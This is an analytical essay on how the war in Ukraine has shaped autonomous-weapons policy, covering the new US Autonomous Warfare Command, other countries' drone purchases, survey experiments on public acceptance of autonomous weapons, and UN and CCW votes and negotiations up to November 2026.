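When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would buy uncrewed weapons and help put them to use. The armed forces would also create new job specialties so that a soldier could make a career in robotics.

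This is a better response to Ukraine's experience than just ordering more drones. Ukraine's advantage came largely from the short distance between its pilots and the workshops, and buying last year's best drone does not reproduce that. Like Hegseth, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a command, and in June it had recommended one for robotics and autonomous systems that would handle training and doctrine, among other things. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth had put a single manager in charge of uncrewed systems and defences against them.

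An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. It called for directing the services on robotics career fields by 4 December and nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation from Congress, but the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress did not act.

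The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The name is an odd choice for a team trying to learn how to adapt, because the French eventually adapted after losing the battle.

A separate command also carries the risk that the rest of the military will treat drones as a job for specialists, while in Ukraine ordinary units use them every day. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth plans for each service to set up its own component of the command, which might reduce that risk.

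### Did the war with Iran change American purchases?

The United States used American-made one-way attack drones against Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026. DroneXL thought this gave more weight to the first Gauntlet's results, which came out a week later. But the war can't explain the 22,320 drones ordered by June, which were well within the existing plan. The Pentagon had picked the 25 competitors on 3 February, and West had described the goal of 200,000 drones before the trials started.

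The Pentagon published its very large budget request in April, after the first strikes. Budgets normally take many months to prepare, so the war probably had little influence on the request, though it may have made the request easier to defend.

The clearer effect was on conventional munitions. The Senate appropriators wrote that American operations in 2026 had exposed shallow munitions stocks and the limits of the country's arms industry. Their bill provides $47.2 billion for additional munitions and related investments, mostly for established missiles such as Patriot interceptors and Tomahawks, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. It also provides an extra $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The war may also have increased American interest in attack drones, but the missile shortage seems to have influenced the appropriators more.

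### How the Hornet came home

The Hornet, an AI-guided loitering munition from an American company, went to Ukraine's army first and built up its combat record there. Weapons usually go to their home country's army before they go to foreign customers.

On 28 July 2026 the Hornet appeared at a demonstration in California during a Marine Corps training exercise. Rozouvan's report on Ukraine's use of the weapon includes a photograph of the launch, credited to the 2nd Marine Division. Ukraine's campaign with the weapon was still under way, so the Marines could compare the demonstration with a combat record only weeks old. By contrast, most buyers of the TB2 after Karabakh relied on footage from a war that had ended.

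The demonstration shows interest but is not evidence that the Marine Corps bought the Hornet. A range in California also can't reproduce Russian jamming or Ukrainian crews' accumulated knowledge of Russian supply routes.

### Britain, Poland, India and Taiwan

Other countries' responses reflect their own enemies and budgets. Britain's June 2025 defence review drew heavily on the war in Ukraine, and the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament. The review called for an army in which a few crewed vehicles fight alongside many reusable and disposable drones. This changes how the army intends to fight, although the plan will take years to carry out.

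Poland is closer to Russia and has put more emphasis on quantity. At the start of 2025 it set up an inspectorate for uncrewed weapons, and in May it agreed to buy almost 10,000 Warmate loitering munitions from a Polish company. Ukraine had already used the Warmate in combat. Poland was producing loitering munitions and had ordered TB2 drones before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the war seems to have sped up an existing policy.

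India is the best test of whether other armies are all copying Ukraine, because it has fought with drones itself. It fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025, and both sides used drones extensively. In July the Indian army chief announced that infantry battalions would get their own drone platoons. This puts drones with ordinary soldiers, much as Ukraine does, but India's own experience is enough to explain the change.

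In July 2025, Taiwan sought nearly 50,000 drones for delivery over the following two years because of the threat of a Chinese invasion. Its geography is very different from Ukraine's. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so short-range FPV drones would be useful mainly against ships near the coast and troops who had landed. A weapon with the Hornet's range of more than 200 kilometres could reach mainland China.

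Of these countries, India had the most direct plan for changing ordinary units, while Poland and Taiwan were mainly buying drones. None of the purchases is good evidence that these governments wanted weapons that choose their own targets, because a person can select every target for a loitering munition or for an "autonomous system" in a British budget.

NATO as a whole has also been studying the war. Its Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future wars, supported the work of Kostiuk and colleagues. They advise NATO to include sea drones in its doctrine and gradually integrate Ukraine's defence companies into European industry. They are cautious about autonomy. They found AI most useful for speeding up analysis and coordination, and thought small teams of people and machines were more practical than autonomous swarms. They published this in February 2026, before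 the large Hornet campaign, so they may have underestimated what AI could do in an attack.

### Is Ukraine the wrong war to copy?

Some analysts fear that Western armies will copy Ukraine's reliance on drones too closely. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, warned in August 2025 that NATO should not replace traditional firepower with drones. Ukraine came to depend on drones partly because it was short of soldiers and artillery shells, and Russia has had years to practise stopping them. NATO's air forces are far stronger than Ukraine's. If they could destroy Russian air defences, they could hit many of the same targets with much larger bombs, and the front might never become a static line where FPV drones cause most of the deaths.

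The Senate appropriators have the opposite worry, that the American military is changing too slowly. Kostiuk and colleagues have a similar concern about Europe. They argue that NATO cannot afford to keep firing expensive missiles at cheap drones, and they cite the many drone incursions into Europe in 2025 as a reason to reconsider.

These arguments are mostly about different lessons, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bronk's warning is most convincing as a case against building an army around FPV drones. Their success owes a lot to a slow-moving front where neither side's aircraft can operate freely, and the next war may not have one. The case for cheap air defence does not depend on such a front. Russia sends long-range drones against cities hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, and Iran's drones were a problem in a war without trenches.

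Ukraine's experience with autonomy applies only partly to other wars. Any capable enemy will jam radio links, so software that can finish an attack without one should be useful well beyond Ukraine. But a model trained on Russian trucks in Ukrainian fields may do badly against Chinese landing craft. An army that buys the software will also need its own data and people who can retrain the model, which the Drone Dominance orders and the purchases in Poland and Taiwan don't provide by themselves.

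## Does evidence that a weapon works make people accept it?

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point out that most people oppose such weapons. This argument has some legal basis, because the Martens clause, an old provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. But the argument depends on public opposition being fairly stable, and that opposition might weaken if the weapons succeed in war.

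Opinion polls taken during a war can't settle whether evidence that a weapon works makes people accept it. People who saw drone videos from Ukraine also saw bombed apartment blocks, heard politicians argue about aid and may have grown more afraid of Russia. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group a slightly different description of a weapon, and then asking everyone the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in descriptions must be the reason. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) gives this as one of the method's main benefits.

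### What people say unprompted

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about machines that make lethal targeting decisions, without telling them how well the machines worked. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% were opposed (nearly 40% of the full sample strongly so), and 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

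Opposition is also common outside the United States. In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the polling company Ipsos reported that 22% of 18,795 people supported using the weapons in war. India was the main exception, with 50% in favour and 37% against. Israelis were evenly split.

That poll took place in December 2018. Ipsos asked the same question again in 2020 and got nearly the same result, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), which came out less than three months after the Karabakh ceasefire. The war's videos evidently did not transform opinion, but they had little reason to, because nearly all of them showed drones whose targets a human selects, and Ipsos had told respondents that the weapons in its question were different from those.

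### Horowitz's experiment

In Horowitz's 2016 article, 48% of American respondents asked a neutral question opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Other respondents first read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), a summary from CNAS, a Washington think tank that published some of his work, says that both kinds of information played a crucial role in shaping attitudes.

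The size of the effect is less clear. Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, describes the respondents who got favourable information as "somewhat less averse" and notes that 50% remained opposed even when asked to assume that the weapons were both necessary and effective. Oddly, that is no lower than the 48% who opposed the weapons without that information, though the two numbers may come from differently worded questions. The respondents were also a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, though their baseline was close to Carpenter's.

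Carpenter's more basic objection was that Horowitz gave people reasons to like the weapons but never described them malfunctioning or killing civilians, so the experiment could mostly push opinion toward support. Carpenter also thought it measured when people set their conscience aside for practical reasons, rather than what they believe is right. Horowitz replied that he had tested favourable information because Carpenter's poll had already found opposition, and that he strongly suspected unfavourable information would increase that opposition.

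Carpenter is right that a one-sided message is a poor way to measure the public conscience, but it is a reasonable way to imitate a battlefield demonstration, since a government that publishes only its successful strikes also sends a one-sided message. However, wars produce bad news too. Carpenter cites Sarah Kreps's research on American drone polls, many of which described the strikes as legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps dropped those assumptions, and fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties.

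### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations-backed force fighting Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone whose human pilot picked the target or one that picked the target itself. All respondents read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

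A control group received no further information. The other groups read data from previous operations on how often each drone made this mistake, and such data is close to a written battlefield demonstration. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use.

| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
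|---|---|---|
| No figures given | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | 13% |
| Modestly higher with a human pilot | 10.2 times | 61% |
| Much higher with a human pilot | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

The study reports the 7% and the odds ratios, and the other percentages are rough conversions from them. A small advantage in accuracy turned a tiny minority into a majority, and a much larger advantage added little. People seem to have cared about which drone was safer for civilians, but not much about the size of the difference.

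Part of the initial aversion came from a belief that machines make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans read the control group's scenario and guessed the risks, which averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But that belief doesn't fully explain the aversion. Even when the stated risks were equal, almost nine in ten people wanted the human pilot, and about a third still did when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

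The experiment also tested two other common objections, about accountability and human dignity. Telling some respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. Respondents who cared more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them seemed willing to put that concern aside when the drone was the safer option. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, by contrast, about 66% of opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line, and 53% said they would be unaccountable. People may sincerely give a moral reason for their opposition and still change their minds when they learn about the consequences.

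However, the result is about civilian deaths, which most of the evidence from Ukraine doesn't address. A guidance module that helps an FPV drone hit its target makes the drone more useful, but it doesn't show that software is better than a pilot at telling a soldier from a civilian. The Russian drone that selected targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians is evidence against that. Armies rarely publish even their misses, but to win over the public with the kind of evidence that worked in this experiment, an army would have to publish error rates for both human pilots and machines.

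### Other countries, and Ukraine

The Nigerian scenario involved terrorists, and people may approve of almost anything aimed at them. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann therefore ran a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. They varied both the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but the American findings don't seem to be unique to the United States.

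*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of public opinion after years of drone warfare. In January 2026, it surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system was the least acceptable use in every country.

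People who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Principled objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly affected support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country would need it against an enemy that had it. In Europe, distrust of Russia was correlated with support for military AI.

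That last finding fits the idea that the war in Ukraine made Europeans readier to accept such weapons, but it is only a correlation. Hawkish people may both distrust Russia and like new weapons. The survey also came before the large AI-guided drone campaigns of spring 2026, and it left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India and Turkey, some of the countries where people have the most reason to think about drones. Jungherr and colleagues mention Ukraine as background but did not vary what respondents knew about it. A direct test would show a random half of respondents the Hornet's combat record, and perhaps show another group an account of the attack on Zaporizhzhia.

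### The nuclear comparison

Horowitz modelled his work on an experiment about nuclear weapons, which face a much older and stronger prohibition than autonomous weapons do. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans whether they would use nuclear or conventional weapons against an important target, and varied how well each would work. Respondents were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons were more likely to destroy the target. Those who still refused seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

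In one version, the target was a laboratory in Syria. A nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy it but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% would have approved of it, according to a passage that a reader quoted in reply to Carpenter.

Sagan and Valentino later found something similar for a war against Iran. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Americans preferred air strikes that would kill 100,000 Iranians, nuclear or not, to a ground offensive that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, but not if the strikes would kill two million civilians. At least 59% would have supported a president who ordered any of the attacks, even if they would have chosen differently.

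Later work qualifies this grim picture. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein found that support for a nuclear strike depended heavily on the number of civilians it would harm. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, from the campaign group World BEYOND War, says that vivid information about the effects on a city reduced support in experiments from 2018, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with variations of the Iran scenario and concludes that people have no general approach to using nuclear weapons and that much depends on the context and the individual.

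The most important qualification comes from an experiment that Sagan and Valentino themselves published in 2025, in which people read arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they would in a real debate. Most arguments had small effects, and counterarguments largely cancelled them, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* from CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs. Only the warning about precedent kept reducing support, while legal and moral arguments had much weaker effects. If opinion on autonomous weapons works the same way, experiments that give people one favourable fact without a counterargument will exaggerate how much a demonstration can change opinion.

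People also answer differently when a question is about a rule rather than a particular case. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area, though many of them might approve of one in a sufficiently frightening scenario. Similarly, someone could choose the safer autonomous drone in Nigeria and still want a ban on such weapons. Because a treaty is a rule, polls that ask about rules may be a better guide to support for a treaty than a commander's choice between two drones.

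### What soldiers think

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that soldiers care more about effectiveness than civilians do. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported that, in the 2013 poll, people with military experience or family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops opposed them most. However, fewer than one American adult in a hundred is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only about half a dozen. Unless the pollsters deliberately recruited more, the active-duty result is very weak evidence. In the UMass survey, active-duty personnel and veterans rejected nuclear strikes on populated areas as firmly as everyone else.

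The soldiers in both surveys answered without being told that the weapon worked, and neither survey singled out the officers who write doctrine and recommend purchases. Those officers may also answer differently in a war. Most people who supported autonomous weapons in 2013 did so to protect their own forces, and that reason becomes much more pressing for a commander who is losing drone pilots and can't replace them.

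### From a questionnaire to a policy

All these experiments measure answers given minutes after reading a few sentences, with no real deaths and no opposing arguments. Respondents must also accept the researchers' figures as true, whereas in a war the figures come from governments and manufacturers with something to gain. Battlefield demonstrations last longer than a questionnaire. Watching hundreds of videos might change opinion more than reading a paragraph does, or people might stop paying attention.

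Politics can also outweigh people's views of the weapon itself. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, a plurality of Democrats came to back the decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it. It seems unlikely that Democrats accepted a weapon with a terrible reputation because of evidence about its military performance.

The public does not make weapons policy, though it has some influence. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing opinion data changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. But a government can buy autonomous weapons for years without most voters noticing.

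### Is moral objection fixed?

A majority in the Nigerian scenario chose the autonomous drone once it was a little safer for civilians, so their objection depended at least partly on what they expected the weapon to do. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in a draft of *Morally Opposed?*, suspected that opposition might reflect doubts about effectiveness as much as moral qualms. In the published version, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that an attitude's stability depends on the strength of the moral conviction behind it and on whether the person objects to the weapon's nature or to its results. Better technology should weaken objections to the results but not objections to a machine deciding who dies.

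The roughly one-third of respondents who still chose the more dangerous human pilot seem to have the second kind of objection, although some may not have believed the figures. Research on torture also suggests that people can keep a moral objection to something despite evidence that it works. Carpenter cites a study by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and others in which some Americans came to support torture when it was effective in the scenario, but a majority remained opposed.

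Soft public opinion doesn't necessarily end a prohibition either. Americans have been willing to approve nuclear strikes in repeated surveys, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Leaders may hold back for reasons that public surveys don't measure, such as fear of retaliation.

Campaigners risk relying too much on the argument that autonomous weapons are unreliable. It is probably their most persuasive argument now, but *Algorithmic Aversion?* warns that it could fail if machines become better than people at recognising civilians. The paper recommends combining it with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself, which appeals to fewer people but would still hold if the software improved.

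## Have governments changed their positions on autonomous weapons?

Few governments have changed their positions on autonomous weapons since AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine. Russia opposed binding rules before the war and still does. The United States made the clearest switch, voting for UN resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against one in 2025. Seven states in or around the war, including Ukraine, abstained in 2024. The war may have influenced them, but six of the seven later objected publicly to negotiating anywhere but the CCW, which could also explain their abstentions.

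### The votes

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which Austria puts forward with a changing group of co-sponsors. The resolutions are not legally binding. All member states can vote, first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. These are the results in the full Assembly:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | What the Assembly did |
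|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up two days of talks in New York |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged CCW members to finish their draft text, with a view to future negotiations |

Human Rights Watch (2024) reports the first two results, and the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the third. In the committee's 2026 vote, 163 states voted in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

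Small changes in the number of yes votes mean very little, because delegations often miss votes. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported that 156 states voted yes in the committee in 2025. Less than a month later, 164 voted yes in the full Assembly, eight more than in the committee. The committee vote rose by only seven between 2025 and 2026, from 156 to 163, so attendance could explain the entire increase.

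A yes vote also commits a government to very little. The United States voted yes in 2024 although, as Human Rights Watch noted, it had vigorously opposed giving anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty. At the CCW conference in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is far fewer than voted yes at the UN, even allowing for the CCW's smaller membership. The no votes and abstentions are more informative than the yes votes, especially when a government explained them.

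The next table shows how the states closest to recent drone wars voted in the full Assembly, along with the main military powers.

| State | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No |
| United States | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstained | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained |
| Poland | Abstained | Abstained |
| Ukraine | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Romania | Abstained | Yes or absent |
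| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| India | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Armenia | Yes | Yes or absent (co-sponsor) |
| Azerbaijan | Absent | Yes or absent |

The 2024 column comes from the roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists only the states that voted no or abstained, so the others are marked "yes or absent". Sixteen of the 193 members did not vote, so most of those entries are probably yes votes, but any one could be an absence.

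Turkey, Israel and China had already abstained in 2023. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and neither voted against nor abstained in December 2025, seven months after its own drone fighting with Pakistan. This doesn't fit well with the view that drone wars harden governments against limits.

### Why did Ukraine and its neighbours abstain?

The main evidence that battlefield experience changed governments' positions comes from 2024. Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Turkey and the three Baltic states all abstained in that year's vote, though several of them had voted yes in 2023. Ukraine was fighting for its survival with drones, Turkey had become a leading exporter of them, and most of the others feared that Russia would attack them next. One possible explanation is that the war made these governments unwilling to give up a useful weapon.

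But the resolution had changed too. In 2024 the Assembly not only expressed concern about autonomous weapons but also set up talks in New York, open to every UN member and outside the CCW. Campaigners liked this because they wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none" (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). States that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW had a reason to abstain, whatever they thought of the weapons.

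In 2025 the sponsors only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" instead of asking for another round of these informal talks. Abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Poland and Turkey still abstained, but the other five states discussed above did not.

The best evidence about motives is a statement that Britain read out in the First Committee on 4 November 2025, available as an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. Britain spoke for 15 states, including Poland, Romania, Turkey, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They wanted any negotiations to stay inside the CCW and to leave open what kind of agreement would result. They praised the Geneva experts' progress and called 2026 a historic opportunity. They did not mention Ukraine, self-defence or the military usefulness of autonomous weapons.

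At the same meeting, about an hour after the British statement, Finland, one of the 15, explained that it was leaving the treaty against landmines because of its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Diplomats can have motives they don't announce, but nothing obvious would have stopped Finland or its allies from giving the same reasons for their position on autonomous weapons.

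The timing also fits the procedural explanation better. AI guidance was still rare on Ukrainian drones in 2024 and became common only from 2025. If the success of this guidance had made these governments hesitate, more of them would have abstained in 2025 than in 2024, but most of them stopped abstaining.

Procedure is only part of the explanation. All 15 states held the same view about the CCW in 2025, but their votes had differed in 2024. Nine, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Finland, had voted for the New York talks. The six that abstained were all NATO members bordering Russia or the Black Sea. Fear of Russia probably made them press an objection that their allies were willing to drop.

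The war could also affect which forum a country prefers. The CCW works by consensus, so a treaty made there would need Russia's agreement. In a process without a veto, other countries could write strict rules that Russia ignored, and Russia's neighbours would come under pressure to sign them. A Polish or Estonian official could therefore insist on the CCW because of the threat from Russia, without being impressed by what autonomous weapons had done in the war.

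Governments with this kind of fear do not all take the same position. Norway, which also borders Russia, co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. Moldova, which lies between Romania and Ukraine, co-sponsored in both 2024 and 2025.

The votes on single paragraphs in 2025 suggest that some governments still had reservations about moving toward negotiations. In the full Assembly, 14 states abstained and five voted against the paragraph that looked forward to future negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Only 13 states withheld support from the resolution as a whole, so at least six others did not support that paragraph in particular. Fifteen states also abstained on a paragraph that only mentioned the New York talks. The totals do not show which states these were.

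This account has two gaps. The British statement came a year after the 2024 vote, so it is indirect evidence of why anyone abstained then. More importantly, Ukraine neither signed the statement nor explained its vote on the resolution in 2025. Ukraine had far more reason than any other country to think about the battlefield, and its 2024 abstention is the one the war is most likely to explain. If so, the effect did not last, or at least not in this form, since Ukraine did not abstain in 2025.

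Poland is a different case. It signed the British statement but still abstained. It had already shown which kind of agreement it preferred in March 2023, when it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles to the Geneva experts to clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The proposal came a year into the war but before Russia put machine vision on the Lancet, so Poland can't have been reacting to AI-guided weapons in Ukraine.

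### Armenia and Azerbaijan

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh offers a small natural comparison, because Azerbaijan used drones to defeat Armenia. Armenia voted yes in 2024 and became a co-sponsor in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of 14 October, does not include Armenia among the original sponsors, but Armenia had joined them by the committee's vote on 6 November. Azerbaijan did not vote in 2024, and in 2025 it either voted yes or again did not vote.

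Armenia's co-sponsorship and Azerbaijan's absence are only weak evidence that suffering from a weapon makes a government keener to limit it. Armenia co-sponsored the resolution five years after its defeat, while it was moving away from Russia, the resolution's most determined opponent. Kazakhstan became a co-sponsor in the same year without having lost a drone war. Armenia also gave up nothing by co-sponsoring, and it still bought new weapons. Azerbaijan's absence is even harder to interpret, because eight other states, including Benin and Dominica, missed the same vote.

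### Russia never moved

Russia opposed a treaty in Geneva for years before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the war did not cause its opposition. Researchers can still check whether its arguments changed after the invasion.

In November 2023 a Russian diplomat told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human operators and make fewer errors. He said that presentations to the Geneva experts, "using concrete examples", had shown the weapons' importance for defence and for dealing with terrorism and mines. Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium and held that existing law was enough (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 28th meeting*, 2023).

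Two years later the Russian delegation said almost the same things. It repeated the claim about effectiveness and errors, and objected to "abstruse or subjective imperatives", such as ethical ones. It also dismissed the May 2025 talks in New York. Ninety-six states attended those talks, but in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia complained that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions there.

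Russia was thus openly arguing from military value, as Scharre and Lamberth's account of arms control would predict. But in both years it said nothing about its own use of such weapons in Ukraine. The war may still have hardened Russia's position, but its votes could not show this because it was already voting no.

### The American switch

The United States' position has changed less than its votes have. In 2023 it supported the resolution but said the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding treaty and that it did not want a process that would compete with the CCW. In 2024 it voted yes again, after it and a few other states had made sure the text contained no mandate for treaty negotiations.

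In November 2025 the United States voted against the resolution and explained why, according to the record at UN Transcripts. It said that some of the wording went beyond what CCW members had agreed. It also objected that the resolution endorsed the New York talks, which it called "not helpful", and would bring the subject back to the Assembly in 2026, before the outcome of the CCW's review conference was known.

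These complaints are all procedural, and they don't explain the switch very well. The United States voted in 2024 for the resolution that created the New York talks, but in 2025 it rejected a text that only referred to those talks and set up no new ones.

The change of government in January 2025 explains more. After Donald Trump returned to office, the United States voted against several UN texts that it had previously supported or let pass. It went from yes to no on a separate resolution about military uses of AI in general, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes, and from abstaining to no on the annual resolution about cluster munitions. Drones in Ukraine are unlikely to explain all three changes.

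Battlefield demonstrations may have contributed to one change in position, that of the United States. Trump's push for "drone dominance" in 2025 was partly a response to the war in Ukraine, and an administration that wants many drones quickly, with more autonomy in some of them, has a motive to avoid new rules. But the previous administration had also refused to negotiate a treaty. The war might help explain why the United States became blunter in its opposition, but not why it opposed a treaty in the first place.

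Israel moved from abstaining to voting no at the same time as the United States. Turkey, whose TB2 has probably gained more from battlefield publicity than any other recent drone, abstained every year from 2023 to 2025.

### Some governments became readier to negotiate

In September 2025, while the United States was moving in the opposite direction, 42 states said in a joint statement at a meeting of the Geneva group of experts that they were ready to begin negotiations based on the group's draft text. Stop Killer Robots considered this the main advance of the year. The 42 included France and Germany, which both have arms industries that would like to sell autonomous systems. Both countries had also seen plenty of evidence of what drones could do through their support for Ukraine's war effort.

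A weapon's success in war does not always make governments less willing to limit it. The 42 governments had not backed away from limits by the autumn of 2025, perhaps because they expected the rules to leave room for most of what they wanted to buy.

A year later the experts finished their work. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Geo News. AFP called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, who writes for a legal advocacy group that wants a treaty, called the experts' report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

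### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

The 15 states behind the British statement had been asking everyone to wait for the CCW's review conference. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and finish it by 2028. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message.

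Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference on Monday. Even so, a clear majority of states supported the seven-state proposal early in the week, and a dozen wanted to go faster and finish within a year.

According to Løvold, by Thursday evening the proposal's key words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Some states wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol. The new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

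On Friday the majority began to make concessions in the hope of winning the support of Russia and the United States. The proposal was briefly for a "framework protocol", then for an ordinary protocol, then for an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer promised a treaty.

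Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, as Jurist explains. This differs little from the old mandate, under which the experts had worked since 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", also without prejudging its nature. They will now write a whole agreement rather than parts of one, but any member can still stop it from becoming law.

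Russia raised procedural objections and insisted that existing humanitarian law covered the weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Løvold says that both countries gradually weakened the text during the week, but the only objections he describes from the last night are Russian. Once Russia refuses, other reluctant governments don't have to reveal what they would have accepted, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have agreed to the two o'clock version.

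Reactions to the result were mixed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, considered it a significant step forward. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

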